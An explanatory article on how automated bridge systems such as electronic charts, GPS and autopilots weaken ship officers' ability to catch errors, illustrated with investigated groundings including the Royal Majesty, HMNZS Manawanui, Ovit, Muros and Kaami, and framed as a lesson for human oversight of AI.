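# How Automation Erodes Ship Navigators' Competence, and What It Means for Human Oversight of AI

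## What did navigators do by hand, and what has automation taken over?

Marine navigation means finding a ship's position, deciding where it should go next, and keeping it clear of the seabed and other ships. On a merchant ship, this is the job of the officer of the watch, who is in charge of navigation for a period of duty that usually lasts four hours. For most of the twentieth century, that officer found the ship's position by observation and marked it in pencil on a paper chart. On most large ships today, a satellite receiver supplies the position, an electronic chart displays it, and an autopilot steers, while the officer monitors the equipment and stands by to take over if it fails. The officer has become an overseer, someone who monitors an automated system and is responsible for detecting and correcting its errors. People who supervise AI systems now have a similar job, and there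 are a few decades more experience in shipping of how well humans do it.

### A watch with a paper chart

Within sight of land, the officer picks two or three objects that appear on the chart, perhaps a lighthouse, a church spire and the end of a breakwater, and reads the compass bearing of each. The officer then draws each bearing on the chart as a pencil line through the object. The ship must lie on each line, so the point where they cross is the ship's position, or fix. Three lines usually form a small triangle instead of crossing at one point, and a large triangle suggests that the officer has misread a bearing or picked the wrong lighthouse. The officer can also measure the distance to a headland by radar, which gives an arc instead of a line.

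The officer then compares the fix with the planned track and predicts the next position by dead reckoning, estimating it from the last known position, course, speed and time. At 12 knots (nautical miles per hour) a ship covers 3 miles in 15 minutes, so the officer marks a point 3 miles ahead along the course and writes the time beside it. If the fix 15 minutes later lies 0.3 miles to the left of the mark, something, probably a current, has been pushing the ship sideways at 1.2 knots. The officer steers about 6 degrees further to the right to cancel the drift, then repeats the process.

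The navigator predicts the ship's position by dead reckoning before observing it, so the prediction and the observation can each expose a mistake in the other. The error in dead reckoning grows over time until a fix corrects it. An officer who works this way checks the position while finding it, and cannot find it without looking out of the window or at a radar screen.

### The same watch with an electronic chart

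The Electronic Chart Display and Information System (ECDIS) is the approved electronic chart that plots the ship's position continuously and can replace paper charts. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency that regulates shipping, adopted technical standards for ECDIS in the 1990s, accepted it in place of paper in 2000, and adopted amendments in 2009 that made it compulsory, according to its *Electronic Nautical Charts (ENC) and Electronic Chart Display and Information Systems (ECDIS)*. These applied first to passenger ships and tankers built from July 2012. Existing ships had until their first survey after a set date, which the UK government's *MIN 390* gives as July 2014 for passenger ships, July 2015 for tankers, and July 2016 to July 2018 for cargo ships, starting with the largest. The rule never covered existing cargo ships under 10,000 gross tonnage (a measure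 of internal volume), according to the Isle of Man Ship Registry's *Manx Shipping Notice 026*, so paper charts are still in use.

In 2018 the Danish Maritime Accident Investigation Board (DMAIB) and the UK's Marine Accident Investigation Branch (MAIB) went aboard ships to see how officers use the electronic chart system, ECDIS. They interviewed 155 users and observed practice on 31 ships in European waters, according to MAIB's *Collaborative study on the application and usability of ECDIS published*. Studies like this show what people do and why better than they show how common it is.

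On such a ship, officers no longer take bearings, plot in pencil or calculate dead reckoning during an ordinary watch. The satellite receiver feeds the ship's position to the chart, so officers can compare it with the planned track at a glance. The autopilot holds the heading or, on more integrated bridges, follows the track itself. Officers like this, with good reason. All of them told the investigators that real-time positioning was a major contribution to safety, and nearly all the masters of paperless ships said they would not go back. One second officer estimated spending at least as much time looking out of the window as before, because there was no need to walk to a chart table.

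Lookout, collision avoidance and the decision to alter course are still human work. So is checking the displayed position against an independent source, such as a radar range or a visual bearing. But the position now appears whether or not anybody checks it, so the check has become an extra chore. Plotting a bearing on ECDIS with a trackball is also harder than drawing it on paper. International rules still require an independent check at appropriate intervals, but DMAIB found officers who thought it counterproductive because it hardly ever turned up a discrepancy. Only those who had encountered a bad chart, or lost satellite positioning without warning, fully understood why the check mattered.

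Everybody uses ECDIS for continuous plotting, but most of its other functions depend on numbers that somebody has to enter. The safety contour is the depth line that ECDIS treats as the border between safe and unsafe water. The officer enters a depth, normally the ship's draught (how far the hull reaches below the surface) plus a margin, and the system picks the matching line from the chart data, or the next deeper one if none matches. According to the figures in *ECDIS-related accidents and the human element* (Sekine, 2021), the small bulk carrier *Muros* had a draught of 6.16 metres and a setting of 8.5 metres, so ECDIS used the 10-metre line as the safety contour. Safety depth is a separate setting that only highlights individual depth figures on the chart that are at or below the chosen value. Some of the voyage planners whom the Danish and British investigators met could not tell the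 two settings apart.

ECDIS searches an area in front of the ship, called the look-ahead zone or guard zone, for shallow water and charted dangers, and raises an alarm if it finds any. The route check runs a similar search along a whole planned route and lists the results. Radar overlay lays the radar picture over the chart. Radar measures the distance to the coast without satellites, so if a breakwater's echo appears beside its charted outline, either the ship's displayed position or the chart is wrong. A second officer on a gas tanker called the overlay "the most important thing for navigation". The overlay needs a fixed object within radar range, so it doesn't help in mid-ocean, and some port inspectors have refused to accept it as a substitute for plotted fixes.

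ECDIS gives the officer work that paper charts never required. A paper chart looks the same to everyone, but an ECDIS display depends on its settings, or as DMAIB put it, "what you get is what you set". The officer has to change the safety settings as the ship nears port, decide which alarms need action, and judge how good the survey behind the display is. That last task is easy to overlook because a clear display can be based on poor data. In 2016 the *Nova Cura* struck a reef that the electronic chart for Greek waters showed in the wrong place. Most of the users in the study handled routes and zoom levels with confidence but struggled to explain safety settings or sensor errors, and most had no formal training in detecting and diagnosing malfunctions. The investigators described the new core skill as that of "a manager and monitor of automated bridge systems", and thought the work had become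 more complex even though it involved less manual labour.

### Bainbridge's argument

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described this predicament before ECDIS existed, in automated industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. Bainbridge argued that designers see the human operator as unreliable, so they automate as much as possible and leave the operator whatever they cannot work out how to automate. Nobody chose these remaining tasks to suit human strengths, and they include the hardest cases. They amount to watching the automation and taking over when it goes wrong.

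Taking over requires manual skill, which fades without use, so an expert who has spent years monitoring "may now be an inexperienced one". It also requires an understanding of how the process behaves. People build this knowledge by trying things and seeing what happens, so classroom teaching alone does little, and they retrieve it well only if they use it often. Bainbridge was especially uneasy about the next generation of operators. The first people to monitor an automated plant are former manual operators who rely on their old skills, but the generation after them can't be expected to have those skills.

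An overseer who takes over also needs to know what is going on at that moment. Manual operators in the plants Bainbridge describes would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour early to get the feel of the process before touching it. An overseer summoned by an alarm has no such time and has to act on minimum information. Since something has usually gone wrong by then, the job also requires more skill than normal running does, when the overseer is likely to have less.

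Monitoring has problems too, according to the analysis. Experiments on vigilance had shown that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour when very little happens. An alarm can keep watch instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm is broken. Making the operator keep a log does not help much, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A deeper difficulty is that the owners installed the computer because it does the job better than the operator, and then asked the operator to check it. In real time, the operator can judge only whether the result looks acceptable.

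Bainbridge therefore concluded that the most successful automated systems, in which people rarely have to intervene, may need the most spending on training. Bainbridge's suggested remedies included a short period of hands-on control in every shift, simulator practice where that is impossible, and automation that fails obviously instead of deteriorating unnoticed.

Some of the plants Bainbridge had in mind can get out of hand within seconds. Ships are slower, and an officer who discovers a fault in open water often has time to think, but discovering the fault is harder. In 1995 the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* followed a false position for hours and ran aground. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, a review of cases from three domains, found that technology had become faster and more reliable but that the ironies Bainbridge described remained. DMAIB applied the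 same reasoning to navigation and concluded that officers remain on standby to take over while the paper-chart skills they would need are eroding. This is weaker independent support than it appears, because the study's passage on taking over from ECDIS repeats Bainbridge's almost word for word, and the evidence behind it comes from interviews and observation, not tests of officers' plotting.

### Five ways to miss an error

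In many failures of oversight, the officer did not notice that the information was wrong or that the chart showed a danger. These failures look the same from the outside, but they can have at least five different causes.

Skill decay is the loss of a skill once held. For example, an officer might have learnt to plot bearings as a cadet but not done it for eight years. If satellite positioning then fails off a rocky coast, the officer may take so long to plot the ship's position that the result is out of date. This example is invented because DMAIB tabulated 15 groundings and did not list lost manual skill as a contributing factor in any of them. That is only weak evidence that skill decay plays no part in groundings, because the investigators chose those cases for the part that ECDIS played in them.

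The 2017 grounding of the Australian border-force cutter *Roebuck Bay* involved a skill the navigator had never learnt, rather than one lost through disuse. The cutter struck a charted reef after a change of route had taken the planned track over it. The navigator had wrongly expected ECDIS to refuse to save a route across a charted danger. Admiralty (2020), the chart publisher of the UK Hydrographic Office, linked this grounding with that of the tanker *Pazifik*, saying that the officers had either misread chart symbols or believed that the magenta mark for an isolated danger was no hazard to their ship. More practice would not have corrected the misunderstanding.

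An officer can also have the necessary skills but lack a current picture of the situation because automation has been doing the work. This is usually called being out of the loop. In 2011, in Scotland's Sound of Mull, the officer of the watch on the *CSL Thames* altered course to avoid another vessel and headed towards shoal water without monitoring the ECDIS. Limited knowledge of the system also contributed, and the audible alarm was off. But an officer who had just plotted a fix by hand would probably have known what lay on that side of the ship.

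Overreliance means trusting an automated system without making the checks that would reveal its errors. DMAIB reproduced a 2018 inspection note about a tanker that sailed from Basra to Fujairah, the length of the Persian Gulf, without one visual or radar check on its satellite position. The crew may well have known how to make the check. Nothing in the note suggests that the position was ever wrong, and the habit of not checking forms on voyages where nothing goes wrong.

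Displays and alarms can also hide errors, and the *Muros* is the clearest example. In December 2016, its second officer changed the planned route by dragging points across the screen, and the new track crossed Haisborough Sand, off the east coast of England. The officer looked over the route on a chart whose scale was too small. The route check flagged the sand among more than 3,000 other warnings, but the officer closed the window without reading them. The guard zone was off and the audible alarm did not work. The depth settings were locked, and none of the deck officers knew the password. Sekine, who works in loss prevention for a ship insurer, attributes accidents like this one largely to user error and improper watchkeeping. DMAIB put more of the blame for ignored alarms on the design of the system, and its view of the route check is more convincing, since one line in a list of 3,000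 is barely a warning. However, the second officer had probably been dozing off in a comfortable chair, which a shorter list would not have prevented.

Groundings tend to have several of these causes, as those of the *Muros* and the *CSL Thames* did, but each cause needs a different remedy. Practice can restore a skill that has faded, while a skill the officer never learned has to be taught. An officer who is out of the loop needs either tasks that maintain awareness of the ship's situation or time to regain that awareness before acting. Overreliance calls for checks that people actually carry out, and perhaps for some first-hand experience of the system being wrong. A buried warning calls for a better display. One rough way to narrow down the cause is to give the officer a chart and a compass on a quiet afternoon and ask for a fix. If the fix is good, a course in plotting would not have prevented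 the accident.

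## How can officers miss a wrong position for hours?

The officers of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* would probably have passed that test. The master had been going to sea for 32 years and the chief officer for 24, and neither had worked on a highly automated bridge before this ship. On the night of 10 June 1995, near the end of a voyage from Bermuda to Boston, the ship ran onto a shoal east of Nantucket Island in clear weather and a calm sea. It was about 17 nautical miles from where the officers thought it was. The accident injured none of the 1,509 people on board but cost about $7 million in damage and lost revenue. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997) traces the error to the first hour of the voyage.

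### A satellite receiver without satellites

The autopilot took the ship's position from a GPS receiver, compared it with a programmed route and corrected the course for wind and current. The radar screen showed the same position on a map, along with the route and the expected buoys. Shortly after the ship left Bermuda at noon on 9 June, the navigator compared the GPS position with one from Loran-C, an older system that uses radio stations on land. The two agreed to within about a mile.

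About 52 minutes after departure, the cable to the GPS antenna came loose at its connector. The signal returned briefly but was permanently lost by 13:12. The cable ran unprotected across the roof of the bridge, where people sometimes walked, but the investigators could not determine what had damaged it.

When it lost satellite data, the receiver switched to dead reckoning, as designed, and went on supplying positions calculated from the gyrocompass heading and the speed from the ship's log. It signalled the change with one second of chirps and the letters SOL and DR in small type on its screen. But the receiver was in the chart room, behind the console where the officers worked, so they probably did not hear the chirps. The installer had not connected the receiver's switch for a loud external alarm.

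The receiver also marked its data as invalid, but the autopilot did not read the mark. Raytheon, which made the receiver, assumed that other equipment would check the mark. STN Atlas, which made the autopilot, assumed that a GPS receiver without satellites would send blank fields, stop transmitting or repeat the same position. The industry's data standard had no agreed way to signal that a receiver of this kind was using dead reckoning. The display on the main console therefore looked the same as before.

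Professional Mariner's *Automated out of the loop and onto a shoal* notes that accounts of this accident use "GPS" to mean both the device and a position from satellites. The officers also confused the two, and for the rest of the voyage they had the device but no satellite position.

### Half a knot

Dead reckoning from heading and speed leaves out any sideways push. The wind blew from the east-northeast while the ship headed north-northwest, so the push came almost exactly from the side. From the loss of the cable connection at 12:52 to the grounding at 22:25 the next day is about 33.5 hours, which gives the average drift:

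17 miles ÷ 33.5 hours ≈ 0.5 knots

This drift is consistent with the weather. The NTSB estimated that such a wind could raise a current of 0.32 knots, enough to account for nearly 11 of the 17 miles, and that wind pressure on the ship's tall superstructure added to the drift. At the ship's average speed of almost 19 knots, a sideways drift of half a knot shifts the track by about a degree and a half, which nobody on the bridge would feel.

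The autopilot did have a check for bad positions. It kept its own dead reckoning and sounded a loud alarm if the GPS position differed from it by more than 200 metres. However, it used the same gyrocompass and the same speed log as the receiver. Let P be the ship's true position and D the drift since the cable failed. Both calculations left out the drift, so both gave P − D, and the alarm compared them:

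(P − D) − (P − D) = 0

The answer is zero whether the ship has drifted 200 metres or 17 miles. A Loran-C position, with some error e of its own, would have given a different result:

(P + e) − (P − D) = D + e

If the drift was steady, the position error D reached one mile after two hours, more than five miles by midnight and nearly 12 by noon the next day. The navigator expected Loran-C and GPS to agree to within a mile near Bermuda and about 500 metres near the American coast. A single check of the Loran-C receiver late on the first evening would have shown a gap several times larger than expected.

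The officers also plotted a fix on the paper chart every hour, as the master required, but they copied the coordinates from the GPS receiver. The autopilot was steering to keep that same GPS position on the planned line, so the plotted fixes fell on the line too. The owner's instructions called for a position check at least every 30 minutes but didn't specify a method, so copying the GPS coordinates would have counted as a check, however often the officers did it.

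### The cues that remained

Several other cues either did not depend on the receiver's calculation or could have revealed that the receiver had changed mode. The table lists them roughly in the order they became available.

| Cue or check | What it could have revealed | Why it failed |
|---|---|---|
| SOL and DR on the GPS screen, from the first afternoon | The position no longer came from satellites | The letters were small and the receiver was away from the console; officers read the coordinates and overlooked them |
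| Loran-C, throughout the voyage | A growing gap between the two positions | Officers treated it as a backup for a GPS failure, which they did not know had happened |
| First buoy of the Boston traffic lanes (BA), about 19:00 on 10 June | The ship was not at the entrance to the lanes | A different buoy appeared on the radar in the expected place |
| Yellow light, then high red lights, from about 20:30 | The ship was far west of the lanes, near Nantucket | The second officer acknowledged the lookouts' reports and did nothing more |
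| Radio call from a fishing boat, 20:42 | A cruise ship was some 16 miles west of the lanes | The call was not urgent and came amid conversation in Portuguese; the second officer may not have heard it |
| Second buoy (BB), before 21:45 | Its absence meant that something was wrong | The second officer told the master that he had seen it |
| Radar at longer range, during the last watch | The coast of Nantucket, where the map showed open water | One radar was off and the other was on its 6-mile range |
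| Depth alarm, perhaps 40 minutes before grounding | The water was far too shallow for the planned route | The alarm was still at 0 metres, its harbour setting, instead of the usual 3 |
| Blue and white water ahead, shortly after 22:10 | Shallow water | The second officer acknowledged the report and kept going |

The chief officer testified that he had compared the two receivers at 17:00 and 18:00 on the second day, and that Loran-C put the ship about a mile to the southeast. But at half a knot the ship would have drifted more than 14 miles to the west-southwest by then, so the difference he remembered was wrong in both size and direction. The NTSB concluded that nobody was deliberately cross-checking the receivers. Even the one-mile gap, if he saw it, was more than three times what the navigator expected in those waters.

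The chief officer's mistake with the buoy is easier to understand. He saw a radar echo at about the time, bearing and distance at which he expected BA, and glare from the setting sun kept him from identifying it by eye. The echo probably came from another buoy, AR, which marks a wreck 15 miles from BA on a bearing of 248 degrees. The error in the ship's position, growing at half a knot, had by then also reached about 15 miles towards the west-southwest, so AR would have appeared on the radar where he expected BA. This was very bad luck, but it also shows how an observation can stop being an independent check, because he used the GPS position to decide which buoy he was looking at.

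The second officer's conduct is harder to excuse. When the master asked about the BB buoy, the second officer said he had seen it. He had not; he was reporting what he should have seen if the GPS position was right. He later explained that he had "checked the GPS and was on track", and that perhaps the radar had failed to pick up the buoy.

The master had been checking the ship's position. He asked about buoy BA three times and buoy BB twice, visited the bridge, and looked at the chart and the radar map. By 22:00 he had the hourly fixes, the map and reports of the two buoys. These all agreed, but they all depended on the same receiver. It would have been more useful to ask how the officers had identified the buoys.

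Past experience had also taught the crew to expect a different kind of failure. The GPS signal had sometimes dropped out for a few minutes, which made the radar map jump about and usually set off the position alarm. The officers had learnt to recognise these signs, but on this voyage the map moved smoothly and the alarm did not sound. The NTSB suggested that they had come to rely on the alarm, which was meant as a backup, and had stopped looking at the receiver's status display. Wiener and Curry, who studied cockpit automation, had called this a "primary/backup inversion" in 1980. The receiver had also worked well for more than three years, so checking it against a second source may have seemed unnecessary. The autopilot's manual warned that a navigator might lose interest in overseeing a system that worked faultlessly.

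### What the Board blamed

The NTSB listed four elements of the probable cause. The first was "the watch officers' overreliance on the automated features of the integrated bridge system". The second was the cruise line's "failure to ensure that its officers were adequately trained" in those features and in what they meant for teamwork on the bridge. The third was "deficiencies in the design and implementation" of the system and in its operating procedures. The fourth was the second officer's "failure to take corrective action" despite several signs that the ship had left its route. The NTSB also cited "the inadequacy of international training standards" for officers on ships with integrated bridges, and of international standards for the "design, installation, and testing" of those systems, as contributing factors.

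Of the five causes set out earlier, overreliance is the most obvious here. The officers were also out of the loop, since nothing in their routine required them to work out where the ship was. They may also never have acquired some of the necessary knowledge. The second officer had learnt the system in three weeks on board by reading manuals, watching colleagues and using it in normal conditions, which gave him little chance to see it fail. The evidence about what the officers knew is mixed, however, because they testified that they understood what SOL and DR meant. Skill decay explains very little, because reading a Loran-C receiver or switching a radar to a longer range doesn't require seamanship that a few years of automation could have eroded.

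Equipment design deserves at least as much weight as the officers' trust. According to the report, a connected external alarm, or an internal one that somebody had to silence, would have alerted the crew soon after departure. An autopilot that read the invalid-data mark would not have kept treating the positions as good. Neither change would have required more vigilant officers. The last two hours are different, because by then the lookouts were giving the second officer better information than the screen, and he did not use it.

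### The wrong mode

The *Royal Majesty*'s officers thought the receiver was using satellites when it was using dead reckoning. Believing that an automated system is in one mode when it is in another is called mode confusion. The NTSB compared the officers' error with the 1992 crash of an Airbus A320 near Strasbourg. The pilots wanted to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees but set a descent of 3,300 feet a minute, and the two modes looked almost identical on the display.

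A version of this problem developed much faster aboard a New Zealand naval ship, HMNZS *Manawanui*, on 5 October 2024. The ship was surveying the seabed off Samoa with 75 people on board when it ran onto a reef. Everyone abandoned ship, and it sank the next day. The New Zealand Defence Force (NZDF) published the final report of its inquiry, *Court of Inquiry*, in April 2025. Much of the report's timeline comes from the ship's voyage data recorder, which captured the conversation on the bridge and the movements of the controls.

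The ship steered with two azimuth thrusters, propellers that can swivel to push in different directions. Under manual control, the officer of the watch turned them from the bridge. In autopilot, the manual controls could not change the ship's course. The inquiry inferred from the thrusters' movements that the ship had switched from autopilot to manual and back twice in the nine minutes before 18:13. By then it was heading towards the reef in autopilot.

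At 18:14:47 the officer tried to turn to starboard, away from land, but the ship kept going straight. About a minute later he told his supervisor that he could not steer to starboard. They added power and then tried to go astern. At 18:17:00 the controls were at full power astern, but both thrusters were still pushing the ship ahead. The ship was moving at about 6 knots before the attempted turn and 10.7 knots when it first struck the reef at 18:17:59.

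Nearly ten more minutes passed before somebody asked whether to take the ship out of autopilot. Control of the thrusters then returned within about half a minute. The officers had wrongly diagnosed a thruster failure, but the first step on the emergency card for that failure was to switch from autopilot to manual, which would have fixed the real problem.

NZDF's *Final Court of Inquiry into HMNZS Manawanui grounding and sinking in Samoa* (2025) found that neither the commanding officer nor the supervisor on the bridge held the required endorsement, a certificate that an officer understands a particular ship's systems and handling. The officer of the watch held one, but the inquiry judged him ineligible for it because he had not completed the required courses. No authoritative document set the minimum qualifications and experience for the ship. The inquiry concluded that these gaps, together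 with inexperience in planning and conducting surveys, contributed to the grounding. It listed 12 contributing factors in all, including poor supervision, haste and weak risk management.

The design of the controls is not among the 12. The inquiry found no evidence of a power loss or a steering failure, but working equipment can still mislead the person using it. On this ship, an officer could order the thrusters astern at full power while they continued to push ahead. The NTSB had argued in 1997 that a display should make the current mode, and any change of mode, clearly evident to the operator. The lack of evidence of a fault does not show whether the *Manawanui*'s bridge met that standard. According to the NZDF announcement, the head of the navy, Rear Admiral Garin Golding, did raise a related difficulty, saying that the lack of commonality across the fleet forces people to adapt to new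 procedures whenever they change ships.

Mode confusion can arise from more than one of the five causes. On the *Manawanui*, the best-supported explanation is that the officers had never properly acquired the knowledge they needed and lost track of the ship's state after several changes of mode. The design of the controls may have helped hide the mistake. Overreliance does not fit, since the officers noticed within about a minute that something was wrong and then distrusted thrusters that were working. More frequent position checks would not have helped, because the officers knew where the reef was.

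### When the signal itself is false

A satellite receiver can also go wrong with its antenna cable intact. Jamming blocks out the weak satellite signals with radio noise. Spoofing replaces them with counterfeit signals, from which the receiver calculates a false position. A jammed receiver is in much the same state as the one on the *Royal Majesty*, and what the officers see depends on how the manufacturer designed it to handle the loss of signals. Spoofing is potentially worse, because the receiver may detect no fault and so not mark the position as invalid.

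The *Royal Majesty*'s alarm would have caught a counterfeit GPS signal that suddenly shifted the ship's reported position by a mile, but it might have missed one that shifted it gradually. Whenever the autopilot accepted a GPS position, it restarted its own dead reckoning from there, so a false position that drifted by less than 200 metres between comparisons could in principle have led the ship anywhere without triggering the alarm.

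Two accidents in 2025 drew wide attention to this danger. In May the container ship *MSC Antonia* ran aground in the Red Sea near Jeddah, and in June the tankers *Front Eagle* and *Adalynn* collided in the Gulf of Oman. Ships in both regions had been reporting interference with satellite positioning, and people soon suspected that it had played a part. But interference in the area, or even jumps in a ship's broadcast position, shows only that a receiver was affected. To establish a cause, investigators need to know what position the officers' displays showed, whether the officers steered by it, and what the radar showed at the time.

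The link is also less direct for a collision than for a grounding. A false position can put a ship on a charted reef while the screen shows deep water. But radar shows another ship at its true distance and bearing whatever the satellite receiver shows, and officers can often see that ship from the window. Interference could still distract the officers or corrupt the positions that ships broadcast to one another, but that explanation must also cover why neither radar nor the lookout prevented the collision. Without such evidence, nobody can say which of the five causes either accident illustrates.

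### What makes a second source independent

The NTSB recommended that integrated bridges compare positions from several independent receivers and alert the crew when they differ significantly. Whether two sources are independent depends on the type of failure. A second GPS receiver with its own antenna would have exposed the *Royal Majesty*'s loose cable, but a jammer could block both receivers at once. Adding Galileo, the European satellite system, helps if GPS itself breaks down but may not help against a jammer that covers both. Loran-C was a better check on GPS because it used powerful transmitters on land, but the United States shut its stations down in 2010.

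Near the coast, an officer can still check the position against radar ranges, visual bearings and the depth of the water. Officers told DMAIB that such checks were counterproductive, and on the *Royal Majesty* they would have been right for more than three years. But the checks take little effort. With a drift of half a knot, one good independent fix in each four-hour watch keeps an undetected error to about two miles, while the error can keep growing if the officer checks only the satellite position.

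The order of the check also matters. An officer who looks at the electronic position first and then searches the radar for something that agrees with it can mistake the wrong buoy for the right one. It is safer to identify an object by its features, such as the rhythm of its light, work out the ship's position from it, and only then look at the electronic position.

In mid-ocean there may be nothing to take a bearing on, and an error of several miles usually does no harm there. The error becomes dangerous as the ship approaches land, which is also when officers can start to check their position against buoys, lights and soundings. Most of the cues that the *Royal Majesty*'s officers missed came in the last four hours before the grounding.

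## What do investigations of electronic-chart groundings find?

The officers of the *Royal Majesty* steered by a false position, but the chemical tanker *Ovit* had its true position on the screen when it ran aground in the Dover Strait on 18 September 2013. It was following a planned route that crossed a charted shoal. At least four other ships grounded around Britain between 2008 and 2020 while ECDIS showed their correct positions, and their officers failed to notice the hazards ahead.

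### Nineteen minutes on the Varne Bank

*Ovit* was carrying vegetable oil from Rotterdam to Brindisi. According to MAIB's *Report on the investigation of the grounding of Ovit* (2014), the third officer, on his first contract as a qualified officer, planned the route with no guidance or supervision. He checked it by scrolling along the track and zooming in on each leg, but did not notice the Varne Bank, a shoal with lit buoys on either side. On the planning checklist he ticked "no" beside the question about routing hazards. The master did not look at the route before sailing, and the chief officer did not look ahead along it when he took over the watch at 02:30.

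The chief officer set the ECDIS to roughly the same range as the radar beside it. At that setting, the ECDIS enlarged a general chart drawn at 1:350,000 and covered the display with vertical bars to warn that important detail might be missing. He did not know what the bars meant. The ship had a 1:45,000 chart of the area, but the function that would have loaded it automatically was off.

The safety contour was at 30 metres, the manufacturer's default. The company's own formula added squat (the extra depth to which a moving ship sinks in shallow water) to the draught and multiplied the result by one and a half:

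(7.9 m + 1 m) × 1.5 = 13.35 m

ECDIS would then have used the 20-metre line, which would have made the bank much easier to see. With the contour at 30 metres, the ship routinely crossed into supposedly unsafe water. It did so harmlessly at 02:51, and again at 04:17 on its way to the bank.

No alarm sounded, either because the installer had never configured the output to the loudspeaker or because somebody had changed it later. A menu option had almost certainly disabled the safety contour alarm as well. The permitted distance from the planned track was set to zero, so the system kept logging meaningless off-track alarms.

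The ship stopped on the bank at 04:34, and the chief officer thought the engines had failed. When the coastguard radioed at 04:49 to ask whether the ship might be on the Varne Bank, he reported an engine problem and about 10 metres of water under the keel. Four minutes later he zoomed in on the ECDIS and saw where the ship was.

Dover Coastguard also missed a warning. At 04:11 an alarm there showed *Ovit* heading for the bank. A trainee silenced the alarm with a menu option meant for ships that could safely cross it, then went back to a radio conversation with another vessel.

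### How a route comes to cross a sandbank

In May 2008 the chief officer of the dry cargo ship *CFL Performer* changed the planned route on the ECDIS, and the new track crossed Haisborough Sand. According to MAIB's *Grounding of general cargo vessel CFL Performer*, the ship ran aground 29 minutes after the officer of the watch altered course to follow the new track. The chief officer had given the route only a cursory look, the master had not checked it, and nobody had used the automatic route check. ECDIS was the ship's primary means of navigation, but none of the watchkeeping officers had trained on it.

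The *Muros* hit the same sand eight years later. Although 3,000 warnings went unread, its second officer did check part of the new track, as MAIB's *Report on the investigation of the grounding of Muros* (2017) describes. On a small-scale chart, the track seemed to pass close to another shoal, Cross Sand. When she zoomed in, the system switched to a more detailed chart, which showed that the track was more than a mile clear. The track also seemed to pass close to Haisborough Sand, but she understandably assumed from this one example that the small-scale chart was exaggerating the danger again, and she did not zoom in.

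She was also planning the route while keeping watch. The master had noticed only after sailing that the route was not the one he preferred, and he asked her to change it when she relieved him at midnight. He left the bridge without waiting to check the new route.

The small cargo ship *Kaami* struck a shoal off the west coast of Scotland in March 2020 and became a total loss. MAIB's *Grounding of the general cargo vessel Kaami* (2021) reports that only the master ever looked at the voyage plan. The company expected the chief officer to plan each voyage and the master to approve it. But the chief officer was busy with cargo, so the master planned the voyage from Ireland to Sweden himself in an hour and a half to two hours. The procedures gave no instructions for checking a plan the master had made, and the chief officer didn't think it was his place to check it.

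When investigators ran the automatic check on the *Kaami*'s route, it listed 479 errors. It listed 15 for the leg on which the ship grounded, including two isolated dangers and the crossing of the safety contour. The route also crossed shallow water north of Denmark, where the ship would probably have grounded if it had got that far.

The other groundings resulted from bad plans, but the *CSL Thames* grounded after the officer turned to avoid another vessel. From that turn on, the accident resembles the others.

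| Ship | How the ship came to head for shallow water | Check not made | Safety contour | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *CFL Performer*, 2008 | Chief officer changed the route | Automatic check; master's check | 30 m | Did not activate; look-ahead zone not set |
| *CSL Thames*, 2011 | Officer turned to avoid a vessel | Look at the ECDIS before or after the turn | 10 m, unsuitable for the draught | On screen only; sound disconnected |
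| *Ovit*, 2013 | Third officer planned the route | Automatic check misread or not used; master's check | 30 m; 20 m line appropriate | No sound; contour alarm disabled |
| *Muros*, 2016 | Second officer changed the route | Close look at the sand; warnings unread; master's check | 8.5 m, so 10 m line | No sound; guard zone off |
| *Kaami*, 2020 | Master planned the route | Automatic check; any second person's check | 5 m, with a draught of 5.4 m | No sound; look-ahead off |

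### Settings that defeated the system

The contour was set too deep on some ships and too shallow on another. On *Ovit* it was too deep, so the screen marked a good deal of safe water as unsafe. The Nautical Institute's *ECDIS-assisted grounding* describes a similar problem on *CFL Performer*, where a 30-metre contour made the shallows hard to see at the scale in use. On *Kaami* the contour was shallower than the ship's draught, so ECDIS could in principle have coloured water as safe when it was too shallow for the ship to float in.

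Whether the *Kaami*'s setting caused the grounding is less clear. Even with the contour set at 5 metres, according to the MAIB, the look-ahead alarm would have sounded three minutes before the ship crossed it, if somebody had turned the alarm on. At 10.6 knots, that is about half a mile. The setting had stayed the same since the crew joined a month earlier, so it is better evidence of how well they understood the system than of why the ship hit the shoal. On the *Muros*, where the contour was deeper than the draught, the second officer still sailed for half an hour through water that the screen coloured as unsafe.

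The *Muros* had a further fault that probably nobody on board knew about. Its safety depth was 7 metres and its safety contour 8.5. When MAIB tried the same ECDIS model in a simulator, the contour alarm worked only if the safety depth was equal to or deeper than the safety contour. Even with the buzzer repaired and the guard zone switched on, the alarm would not have sounded as the ship approached the contour. The manual warned against this combination of settings, but the system allowed it. *Ovit* had an ECDIS of the same make, with a safety depth of 13 metres and a contour of 30, so the same fault may have affected it, although the 2014 report attributes the missing alarm to the menu option.

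The investigators also tried four models from other manufacturers. Some did not accept a safety depth shallower than the contour, and some did not let the user switch off the guard zone. Manufacturers could therefore build an approved ECDIS without either weakness.

### Warnings from outside the screen

Some warnings did not depend on ECDIS. On *Ovit*, the deck cadet saw flashing white lights ahead through binoculars but did not identify or report them. MAIB reconstructed the voyage and found that the buoys on either side of the bank became visible at 5 miles, about 25 minutes before the grounding.

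At 01:35 a fishing boat radioed the *Kaami* to warn that it was heading into "shoal waters". The chief officer trusted the master's route, so he thought the warning was about some islands seven miles ahead. He thanked the caller and said he would alter course in a few minutes, then made a 10-degree turn that was already planned. The ship hit the shoal six minutes after the call.

The *Royal Majesty*'s chief officer had misidentified a buoy in much the same way, but on the *Kaami* the mistaken belief came from a colleague's plan, which ECDIS merely displayed.

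### What the officers knew

Lack of training is an obvious explanation for the grounding of *CFL Performer*, but it explains the later accidents less well, because the officers of *Ovit*, *Muros* and *Kaami* had all taken a general ECDIS course and further training on the model they used. For *Ovit*, MAIB concluded that the training had been ineffective, insufficient or both. The master had shared a classroom with junior officers and had been too embarrassed to ask questions.

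After the accident, the investigators showed *Ovit*'s deck officers the automatic check of their route, which listed a risk of grounding on the Varne Bank. The words "no alarms" lower on the page referred to the system's data inputs, but the officers took them to mean that the route was clear. They had never properly learnt to read the page, and its layout made the mistake more likely.

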